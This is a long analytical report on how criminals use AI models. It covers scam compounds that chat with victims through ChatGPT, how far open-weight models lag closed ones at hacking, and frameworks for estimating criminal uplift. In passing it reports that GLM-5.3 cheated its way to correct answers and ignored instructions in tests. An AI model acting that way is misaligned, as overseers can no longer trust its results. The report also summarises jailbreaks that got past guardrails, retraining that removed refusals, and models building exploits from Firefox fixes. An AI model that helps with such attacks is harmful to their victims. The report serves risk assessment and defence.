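These results show that a 2025 model could pass as a friendly stranger for a week, but they are weaker evidence that it could outperform a professional scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while many scammers have months of practice and face violence if they fail. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool. Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending someone money. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, which left a small sample.

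A single instruction made the models hide that they were AI, and three popular content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations tested. The filters look for harmful content, but most messages in such a scam are friendly and harmless on their own.

### Does AI replace trafficked workers?

Chat workers already use AI routinely. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues questioned from late 2024 into 2025 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They pasted in a victim's messages, asked for a reply or translation, and copied the result back into the chat. A few compounds were testing ways for one worker to handle several conversations at once. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model.

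A rough calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose a compound buys a worker for $6,000 and keeps them for a year, which comes to $500 a month. A wage in the middle of the reported range adds $500. If 300 workers share the cost of a $30,000 monthly bribe, that adds $100 each, and food, housing and guards might add $200. The total is $1,300 a month. If the worker chats with 100 people a day for 26 days a month, the compound spends 50 cents per working day on each person the worker chats with.

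AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. Suppose the model sends each victim ten messages a day. For each message, it reads 6,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation and writes 100 tokens. These counts include the extra steps for memory and timing. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, this costs about 20 cents per victim per day.

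| Who does the chatting | Cost per month | Cost per victim per day |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, with all costs included | $1,300 | 50 cents |
| Worker who gets no wages and whom the compound later resells for $6,000 | $300 | 12 cents |
| Model at the assumed prices | $507 | 20 cents |
| Model at a tenth of those prices | $51 | 2 cents |

The model costs less than a worker who receives wages, but more than one forced to work unpaid. If model prices fell by 90%, it would be far cheaper than either. The calculation leaves out the cost of building and supervising the AI system. It also leaves out the ransoms that compounds collect from workers' families, which give the bosses another reason to keep trafficking people even when a model could do the chatting for less.

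By early 2026, Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's cybercrime work, had not seen AI reduce trafficking but expected it to do so later, according to Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims*. He thought gangs would need fewer low-level workers but would still need recruiters, engineers and people to handle the money. These were his impressions, and the article gave no count of trafficking victims.

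AI may make trafficking easier for now. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, said that fake job advertisements used to contain mistakes that gave them away, but criminals could now produce convincing ones in seconds. Translation software also lets compounds use workers who do not speak the scam victims' languages, so traffickers can target more people. Fortune (2025) reported that more young people from Myanmar and Cambodia were working in the compounds, though it linked this to political instability and a lack of jobs.

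Recent construction does not suggest that the gangs expect to need far fewer people. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. Some of these may replace compounds that the authorities raided. Continued demand for speakers of European languages suggests that AI translation has not made those skills worthless.

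Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to push gangs toward automation, because a model does not need a dormitory or guards, and investigators cannot find it by looking for a building full of captive workers. *Scam centres* (2026), by the organized-crime research group GI-TOC, suggests that large compounds may give way to smaller, connected operations, which AI would make easier to staff.

Even then, people would probably still handle the final stage for some time. Insiders said that the gangs trusted only their best people to get the money, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. In the 300-person division, replacing all the chat workers would leave about 39 people. If AI brought in more trusting victims than those 39 could handle, the gang might hire more specialists.

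### What open weights would add

So far, scam compounds have had little need for open-weight models. The insiders already used ChatGPT in their daily work, ordinary translation services cover most of the languages they need, and closed models are unlikely to refuse a request for a friendly message. Under the adoption rule, open weights would therefore add little to the chance of success. The experiment by Gressel and colleagues used only closed models, so it does not show whether an open-weight model would be as good at winning trust.

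The main benefit to scam compounds of running open-weight models themselves would be protection from being cut off. OpenAI banned the Poipet group, as well as three accounts after the Associated Press shared its findings. But software such as CloudSeven can switch from one company's model to another, so losing one account may cause only a short interruption. CloudSeven also offers several open-weight model families, but it reaches them through online services, which can also close a customer's account.

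Open weights could also solve a privacy problem for the gangs. Insiders told the researchers that they had strict orders to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government. This objection would not apply to a Chinese open-weight model running on the gang's own computers, because it does not need to send conversations to its developer. Police could still seize the computers in a raid.

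Savings may matter more if compounds automate most of the chatting. At the prices assumed above, replacing the 261 chat workers in the 300-person division with a closed model would cost about $132,000 a month in fees. A gang paying that much would have reason to buy or rent hardware to run an open-weight model, if the model could hold a convincing conversation.

Stricter controls on closed models would make open weights more attractive. Di Girolamo recommends that AI companies check the identity of customers who connect models to their own software, and that translation companies watch for usage patterns typical of scams. Neither measure would affect a gang that runs a downloaded model itself.

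Investigators would also lose a source of evidence. After a tip from WhatsApp, OpenAI found messages from the Poipet group about workers' debts, apparent detention and escape attempts, and it shared information with the authorities. If the group had used a downloaded model, OpenAI would not have had those messages.

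## How long frontier abilities take to reach criminals

A new AI ability usually appears first in a closed model. It changes ordinary crime through open weights only after an open-weight model matches the closed one, someone builds that model into a tool that takes little skill to use, and criminals change their habits. Researchers measured the capability lag several times in 2026, but estimates of the packaging and adoption delays are mostly guesswork based on a few dated cases.

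### The UK government's tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

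One part of the test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. The easiest 18 needed only a technical background, while the hardest eight would usually take someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

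The other part used simulated company networks. The one AISI described in detail has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sticking to a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. Its lag behind the frontier on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the range of 4 to 7 months fits only the best open-weight model.

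The simulated networks had no defenders or security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack on a real company would succeed. They are better evidence of how far open models lag behind closed ones, because both faced the same easy conditions. The lag could still be longer in a defended network if newer closed models are also better at avoiding detection.

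### Why other estimates differ

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would soon match them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close in August. Z.ai had let the model practice finding flaws during training, and it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

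In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an index that combines several hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models of October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

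Epoch's lag looks longer than AISI's in large part because the two groups count differently. AISI counted back from the day the open-weight model came out, while Epoch apparently counted back from October. GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.4 but did not quite match GPT-5.5. Its weights came out almost six months after GPT-5.4 and about four months after GPT-5.5, so by AISI's method it lagged by four to six months, much like GLM-5.2. Epoch's method is more useful for judging what a criminal can download on a given day, because it includes the wait for the next open-weight release.

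The measured lag depends even more on the choice of test. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that measure there was no lag. It did much worse at long attacks: the security research firm Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Even so, this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

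The lag in general ability is shorter than the lag in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May figure is an average since January on an index of general ability, so a single strong or weak release affects it less than it affects the October estimate for hacking. The two lags could also differ in substance, because a developer can train a model for one ability, as Z.ai did, and a closed model can suddenly improve at hacking without improving as much at everything else. On Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. The lag in hacking is the relevant one for a ransomware affiliate, but a scam compound needs a model that can hold a conversation, which hacking tests don't measure.

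### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights in July 2026. In the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

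Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulation had nobody to notice failed attempts, and a real victim might notice them.

Hacking ability had improved by November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were due. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a benchmark whose makers also sell training environments for AI, had models attack 100 test websites and similar targets. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 12, and Claude Opus 5 led with 22. The benchmark probably understates Kimi's gap to the frontier, because it did not include Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two models at the top of Epoch's hacking index.

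### What the models cost to run

AISI also compared prices. The figures for short tasks cover only those that both models solved every time.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long run in the simulated network | About $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $46 for GLM-5.2, $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| One short task | $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $6.12 for GLM-5.2 |
| One short task | $12.50 for Opus 4.5 | $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |

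These are the developers' advertised prices for using the models online. Running a downloaded copy could cost more if the hardware sat idle much of the time. The cheapest run, by DeepSeek V4-Pro, was also one of the least successful and did not get far into the network.

Choosing GLM-5.2 over Opus would save a ransomware affiliate about $39 on a long run, which is small compared with the smallest ransom worth demanding, likely thousands of dollars. Price matters more to criminals who make many attempts that each bring in little money. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Johnson (2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models.

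Most criminals would have to rent machines to run the leading open-weight models, but smaller models are catching up. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year of its release. If that still holds, and applies to hacking as well as general ability, a criminal could run the equivalent of GPT-5.5 at home by April 2027.

### Attacks on Firefox for $1,000

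When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code is often public before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take much time and expertise.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether a hacker with little skill and money could use GLM-5.3 to build attacks from published Firefox fixes. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 in computing each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12. Since Firefox now updates every week, an attack that took two days to build could work for about five more days, or longer against people who are slow to update.

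Getting to that point was much more expensive. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, or about $17,000 for each version they attacked. A group that spent $100,000 on preparation and then attacked every weekly version for a year would pay about $2,900 per version. At either price, the work makes more financial sense for someone who can sell the result or use it on many victims. The money may also be wasted, as spending another $100,000 or so on Chrome produced no successful attack. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since fixed a separate flaw that the later attacks needed, so the next ones may cost more.

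Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Mythos Preview, a closed model, had already built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. This success rate is not comparable with Epoch's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch counted whole releases. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April, but by the end of August anyone could download a model that did similar work.

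### When guardrails lengthen the wait

AISI and CAISI turned off some of the closed models' guardrails in their tests to measure what the models could do. Criminals usually face those guardrails. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

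A criminal who can't get past such refusals first gets the chance to use the ability when an open-weight model is released, so the lag understates how much changes that day. GLM-5.3's guardrails are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the guardrails in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox researchers met no refusals from GLM-5.3 when they described their work as a security exercise.

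Other closed models are easier to misuse. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on all kinds of requests. A criminal with a working jailbreak doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to match them.

### From weights to a criminal service

Criminals notice new open-weight models quickly. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On June 25, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak, and that some had got it to explain how to get around its own restrictions.

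It is harder to say how long criminals take to turn a model into a product. Nytheon AI, a chatbot service that Group-IB tested in April 2025, was supposedly built on DeepSeek and other open-weight models. If it used DeepSeek-R1, which came out that January, the sellers needed no more than about three months. But they did not say which version they used, and a chatbot is much simpler to package than an agent that can attack a network. An agent also has to do what the customer wants, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by Irregular (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A seller would have to spend time correcting such behavior or deal with angry customers.

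Updating an existing service should be much faster than building a new one. Some of the software that scam compounds and ransomware affiliates use can already switch between models, so its developer may only have to connect a new model and test it. The packaging delay might be months for the first product of its kind and days for each later improvement.

### Why criminals may be slow to switch

Axios reported in mid-2026 that hackers preferred Claude and ChatGPT to open-weight models, which suggests a slow switch to open-weight models. But it also reported that obstacles to using AI, including high costs and the lack of a reason to change tactics, were starting to fall. According to the security company Sygnia, a lone hacker had used AI to complete a cloud attack in 72 hours, when it would normally take weeks.

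Criminals may not need the most advanced abilities. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria wrote in September 2026 that opportunistic attackers were doing well with flaws that were years old, and that their use of undisclosed flaws had not visibly increased. On this view, most criminals don't need a model that is better at finding new flaws. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects more from private models because they could help with many tasks at once, letting one person supervise several agents as they break into networks and move through them. The two views overlap, since Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

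Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to help find two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and PHP's developers published emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

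By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported the feared mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. GLM-5.3 had been available for almost two months by then, and in the Firefox study it had needed two days at most. A capable downloadable model was apparently not enough to produce mass attacks within five days. Criminals also need a way to make money from thousands of hacked websites, and the Cl0p gang struggled to make money from its own mass break-in.

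The case is still weak evidence of a long adoption delay. Precautions by website owners may have prevented attacks, and criminals who got in quietly could wait weeks before demanding money. A few fast attacks would not have proved that AI was responsible either, because the Black Basta gang had already built an attack on a newly announced flaw within four days, before any of these models existed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes that month's run of serious flaws as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize, but treats the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

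### A timeline from closed model to common use

The table adds up the three delays for a new hacking ability. Only the first row rests on measurements.

| Step | Short case | Long case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches the closed one | 4 months | 7 months | Measured by AISI |
| Someone sells a service built on it | 1 month | 6 months | Assumed |
| Ordinary criminals commonly use it | 3 months | 24 months | Assumed |
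| Total | 8 months | 37 months | |

The long estimate for adoption time, two years, is loosely based on the forum study by Dupont and colleagues. They judged that criminal use of AI was still experimental in mid-2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out. The tools have improved so much since then that two years may be too long.

For a closed model released in April 2026, such as GPT-5.5, the table puts the first packaged service between September 2026 and May 2027, and common use between December 2026 and May 2029. The earliest and latest dates for common use are 29 months apart. The capability lag accounts for only three of those months, so measuring it more precisely would do little to narrow the forecast. Dating the first sale of each new kind of AI service and counting its customers over time would help much more.

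The steps can also overlap. A seller who already has customers and software that works with any model could offer the new ability within days of the weights' release, which would cut the short case to just over four months.

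## Measuring how much a model helps criminals

To measure a model's uplift, researchers have to compare what criminals can do with it and without it. A model can score well on a hacking test and still be of little use to criminals, because they may already have a cheaper tool or lack a way to collect the money. A scam compound could also save thousands of hours of translation with a model that scores badly on the same test.

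### Four kinds of assessment

| Assessment | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task benchmark | A model attempts a fixed set of problems, such as finding software flaws | Defenders, money and the rest of the crime |
| Trial with novices | Some beginners get the model and others get only ordinary tools | People who buy a finished tool from an expert |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to get harmful help from the model, sometimes after retraining it | How many criminals could do the same |
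| Risk model | Researchers estimate the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage | Anything for which they lack data |

The most common hacking benchmarks use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Developers can repeat these tests cheaply for every new model. Trials with novices measure more directly how much a model helps, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) points out that they are expensive and can only cover models that already exist.

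### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what criminals could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
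4. Look for evidence that open weights add to the risk despite those defenses.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, a model that writes phishing emails may add little risk if email filters catch the messages regardless of who wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though this did not mean they were wrong.

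In early 2024 the researchers judged that open-weight models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images but added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. The second judgment is out of date, since GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. That judgment also depended on defenders continuing to have better tools than attackers.

The measured benefit of a model depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the tools a criminal would otherwise use. Suppose a fraudster succeeds in 2% of attempts with a search engine, 4% with an older open-weight model, 5% with a jailbroken closed model and 6% with a new open-weight model. The new model adds four percentage points over the search engine, two over the older model and one over the jailbroken model. If the jailbreak works only 70% of the time and the fraudster uses the older open-weight model otherwise, the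 realistic baseline is 4.7%, and the new model adds 1.3 points.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still do not make such comparisons systematically. It also warns that a comparison at release cannot show how much harm the model will lead to, because people can later fine-tune it and weaken its guardrails.

### A risk model for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate damage in dollars. They modeled nine kinds of attack and sorted the attackers into five levels.

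| Level | Attacker | Attacks modeled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments |
| 2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords, and access broking |
| 3 | About ten people with up to $1 million | Denial of service, and ransomware against small and large companies |
| 4 | Leading hacking institutions | Sabotage of small and large power utilities |
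| 5 | A top unit of a leading state | Espionage |

None of these covers romance or investment scams, which cost victims far more than ransoms do.

For each kind of attack, the expected damage per year is

A × n × p × D

where A is the number of attackers, n is the number of attempts each one makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the average damage from a success.

In the researchers' most detailed example, a ransomware group of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing systems. The researchers divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' methods, and estimated the chance of completing each step if the previous one succeeded. Without AI, they put the chance of breaking in at 60%, of running malicious code at 50% and of gaining administrator rights at 70%. Multiplying these by the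 chances for the other six uncertain steps gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If ten such groups each made 200 attempts a year and each success caused about $800,000 in damage, the total would be about $102 million a year.

Small improvements at every step can add up to a large one. If AI raised each of the nine chances by a tenth, an attempt would succeed about 15% of the time. If AI guaranteed the break-in but changed nothing else, the success rate would rise only to 10.7%. A benchmark that tests only break-ins could therefore mislead readers about the whole attack.

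Victims' recovery costs make up about 80% of the damage in this example, and ransom makes up the rest. An attacker who destroys data but never collects a ransom, as may have happened in the JadePuffer case, can still cause most of that damage. Harm to victims and profit for criminals therefore need separate estimates.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. Nine security specialists answered for the ransomware attack on smaller companies, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight attacks, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. They then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to get a distribution of possible totals.

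Claude also made estimates for the attack on smaller companies. The table compares some of its most likely values with the researchers' estimates for attackers without AI.

| | Without AI | With 2025 models | With a model that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
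| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |

Better AI hardly changed the size of the ransom. In Claude's explanation, payments depend mainly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, and much less on the attacker's skill. Some of the human specialists argued that gangs already base their demands on a company's size, and that asking for more could put the company out of business. Others thought AI could help gangs find more frightening threats, such as harming a hospital's patients, and so get larger payments.

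Some specialists also doubted that AI would create many new ransomware affiliates, because the main barrier is getting accepted by a gang. LockBit, for example, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, despite lacking an established gang's reputation.

The 2025 models raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The apparent reductions for espionage and for ransomware against large companies came partly from how Claude narrowed the uncertainty ranges.

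These estimates are too uncertain to support precise conclusions. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies using 2025 models, 90% of the totals based on Claude's estimates fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. The human specialists expected much larger increases than Claude did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

The data behind the estimates are also weak. The researchers assumed there were 700 ransomware affiliates and used a series of rough percentages to reduce them to ten groups. They reached one estimate of yearly attempts, 350 per group, by multiplying a success rate by ten to account for the ten people in a group. But most of the sources gave that rate per affiliate, and the researchers elsewhere treat an affiliate as a whole group. Without the multiplication, the estimate would be about 35. They based their final figure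 of 200 more on how much work ten people could do.

This risk model does not distinguish open-weight from closed models, because the researchers assume attackers have full access to the AI. They suggest including the chance that an attacker gets past the guardrails as a factor. If that chance were 40% for a closed model and 100% for an equally capable open-weight one, the open-weight model would add two and a half times as much expected damage.

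### Measuring costs instead of scores

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. They compare this to measuring inflation. Just as a statistics office tracks the price of a basket of ordinary goods, evaluators could track the cost of a "basket of cyber goods" made up of typical attacks.

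The researchers chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on undisclosed flaws. They drew on more than 12,000 cases of hackers trying to use AI, along with records of other attacks. They then used incident data and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers. For each bottleneck, evaluators would measure how long AI takes compared with a person or ordinary software, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user needs and whether AI can repeat the work on many targets.

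Suppose an attack costs $4,000: $500 to find a target, $2,000 to break in and $1,500 to avoid detection. A model that halves the cost of finding targets saves about 6% of the total, while one that halves the cost of breaking in saves 25%. But the second saving disappears if the attacker can buy access from a broker for $439, which is less than the $1,000 it would cost to break in with the model. The right baseline for measuring a model's savings is the cheapest alternative on the market, which may cost much less than doing the work by hand.

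Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now far out of date, on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of tests of avoiding detection and identification but only about 6% of tests of exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that evaluators had paid too little attention to skills such as evasion. However, these success rates do not show how much money an attacker would save.

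Their evidence on AI use also came largely from Google's records of how known, mostly government-backed hacking groups used Gemini. The basket may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary fraud, and the records would not include anyone who ran an open-weight model privately.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous someone could make the larger one by retraining it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. Other developers had often tested only whether the released version of a model refused harmful requests, and retraining can remove those refusals.

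The researchers rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave it access to a command line and a web browser.

The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. In five simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a request in the hacking tests, so removing its refusals made no difference there. It often failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon.

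Trying many times could partly make up for these weaknesses. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a program's code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but the same number on a company's live network would probably attract attention.

In biology, the retrained model was generally a little better than existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests.

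The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier. But the model had only simple tools, and its training included no examples of undisclosed flaws in real software, both of which could have made it look safer.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to changes that concerned catastrophic risks and that its staff could make within 14 business days, so outside reviewers could not ask for a long trial with real users. The gpt-oss model card lists which recommendations OpenAI followed and which it did not.

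Wallace and colleagues also warned against looking only at marginal risk. If each new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the last, no single release seems important, but after ten releases capability has risen by 63%.

The study's main weakness as evidence about ordinary crime is that it did not test fraud or phishing. It tested whether a well-funded attacker could cause severe harm, but many criminals would use the model for routine work or buy a service from someone who had already adapted it.

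### Counting a seller's customers

Murray and colleagues had a related problem when they modeled access brokers, who finish their part of a crime when they sell the stolen passwords. Most of the damage comes later, and the researchers had to guess how often the passwords led to a successful ransomware attack. They suggested linking several risk models, so that the output of one criminal's work becomes the input of another's.

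A larger gap in novice trials is that they can miss rare effects. Suppose 10,000 novices use a new model, and it enables 10 of them (0.1%) to commit a crime they could not have committed otherwise. A trial with 200 novices would probably miss this effect, because there would be an 82% chance that the model made no difference to any participant.

Now suppose ten skilled sellers each build the model into a service and attract 500 customers, for a total of 5,000. If 90% of those customers already had an equivalent kit, the other 500 gain something new. That is 50 times as many people as the beginners who succeeded on their own.

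The two results are not directly comparable, since the 10 beginners succeeded and the 500 customers have only gained access to a tool. If a tenth of those customers succeed, the number falls to 50. If half of the sellers could have built the same service with another model, only 25 of those successes are due to the new one. In general, the number of people whom a model helps through sellers is

S × c × (1 − e) × m × u

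where S is the number of sellers, c is the number of customers each one has, e is the share who already had an equivalent, m is the share of sellers who needed this particular model and u is the share of customers who succeed.

Five hundred customers per seller may be somewhat high for self-hosted chatbots, and the phishing service RaccoonO365 had fewer subscribers than that. But Tycoon 2FA had thousands of users, so one successful seller could reach more people than all ten in the example.

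Researchers could test this more directly by having a few experienced programmers build a tool with the model and giving the finished tool to novices. The forum studies suggest that the results could differ considerably from those of an ordinary trial, because beginners gained little from chatbots but often used ready-made scripts.

### What keeps uplift down

Existing kits are not the only limit on uplift. A market can also become saturated when criminals compete for the same victims. Suppose V companies have a weakness and criminals make n attacks on companies chosen at random. Some companies suffer several attacks and others none, so the number that suffer at least one is approximately

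V × (1 − e^(−n/V))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With 10,000 companies and 10,000 attacks, about 6,300 companies become victims. If AI adds 5,000 attacks, the number rises to about 7,800. There are 50% more attacks but only 23% more victims. The total damage could grow faster than that if some companies pay more than once.

Laundering can limit profits in a similar way. If thefts grow faster than launderers can open exchange accounts, launderers can charge more and take part of the gain from AI. This makes theft less profitable but doesn't return the money to the victims.

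Defenders can also use AI. If a model doubles the number of attacks but helps companies stop 60% of those that would have succeeded, successful attacks fall by 20%. Murray and colleagues left new defenses out of their estimates because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner. That may be reasonable for the first months after a release, but less so as companies update their software and security tools.

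### What an assessment should report

An assessment could account for most of these effects by reporting six things. The table applies them to GLM-5.3, using the experiment in which Ament and colleagues built attacks on Firefox.

| What to report | GLM-5.3 and Firefox | What outsiders can observe after release |
|---|---|---|
| The type of attacker, including skill and budget | Someone with little skill but enough money for preparation | Arrests and exposed servers, which mostly reveal careless criminals |
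| The baseline, meaning the best alternative and its price | A skilled specialist, or a published attack if one exists | Prices of competing tools and services |
| The cost per success, including failures | About $1,000 in computing per version, or $17,000 with preparation | Occasional bills that investigators recover |
| How easily someone could package the result | One seller could supply a working attack to many customers | Advertisements, and customer records from seized services |
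| The remaining bottleneck | Making money from the people attacked | Laundering fees and the share of victims who pay |
| The date when the assessment expires | When Mozilla blocks the method or a better model appears | Software updates and new models |

Cost per success is a more useful measure than cost per run, because a cheaper model can fail more often. If a $46 run succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs $460 on average. An $85 run that succeeds 60% of the time costs about $142 per success.

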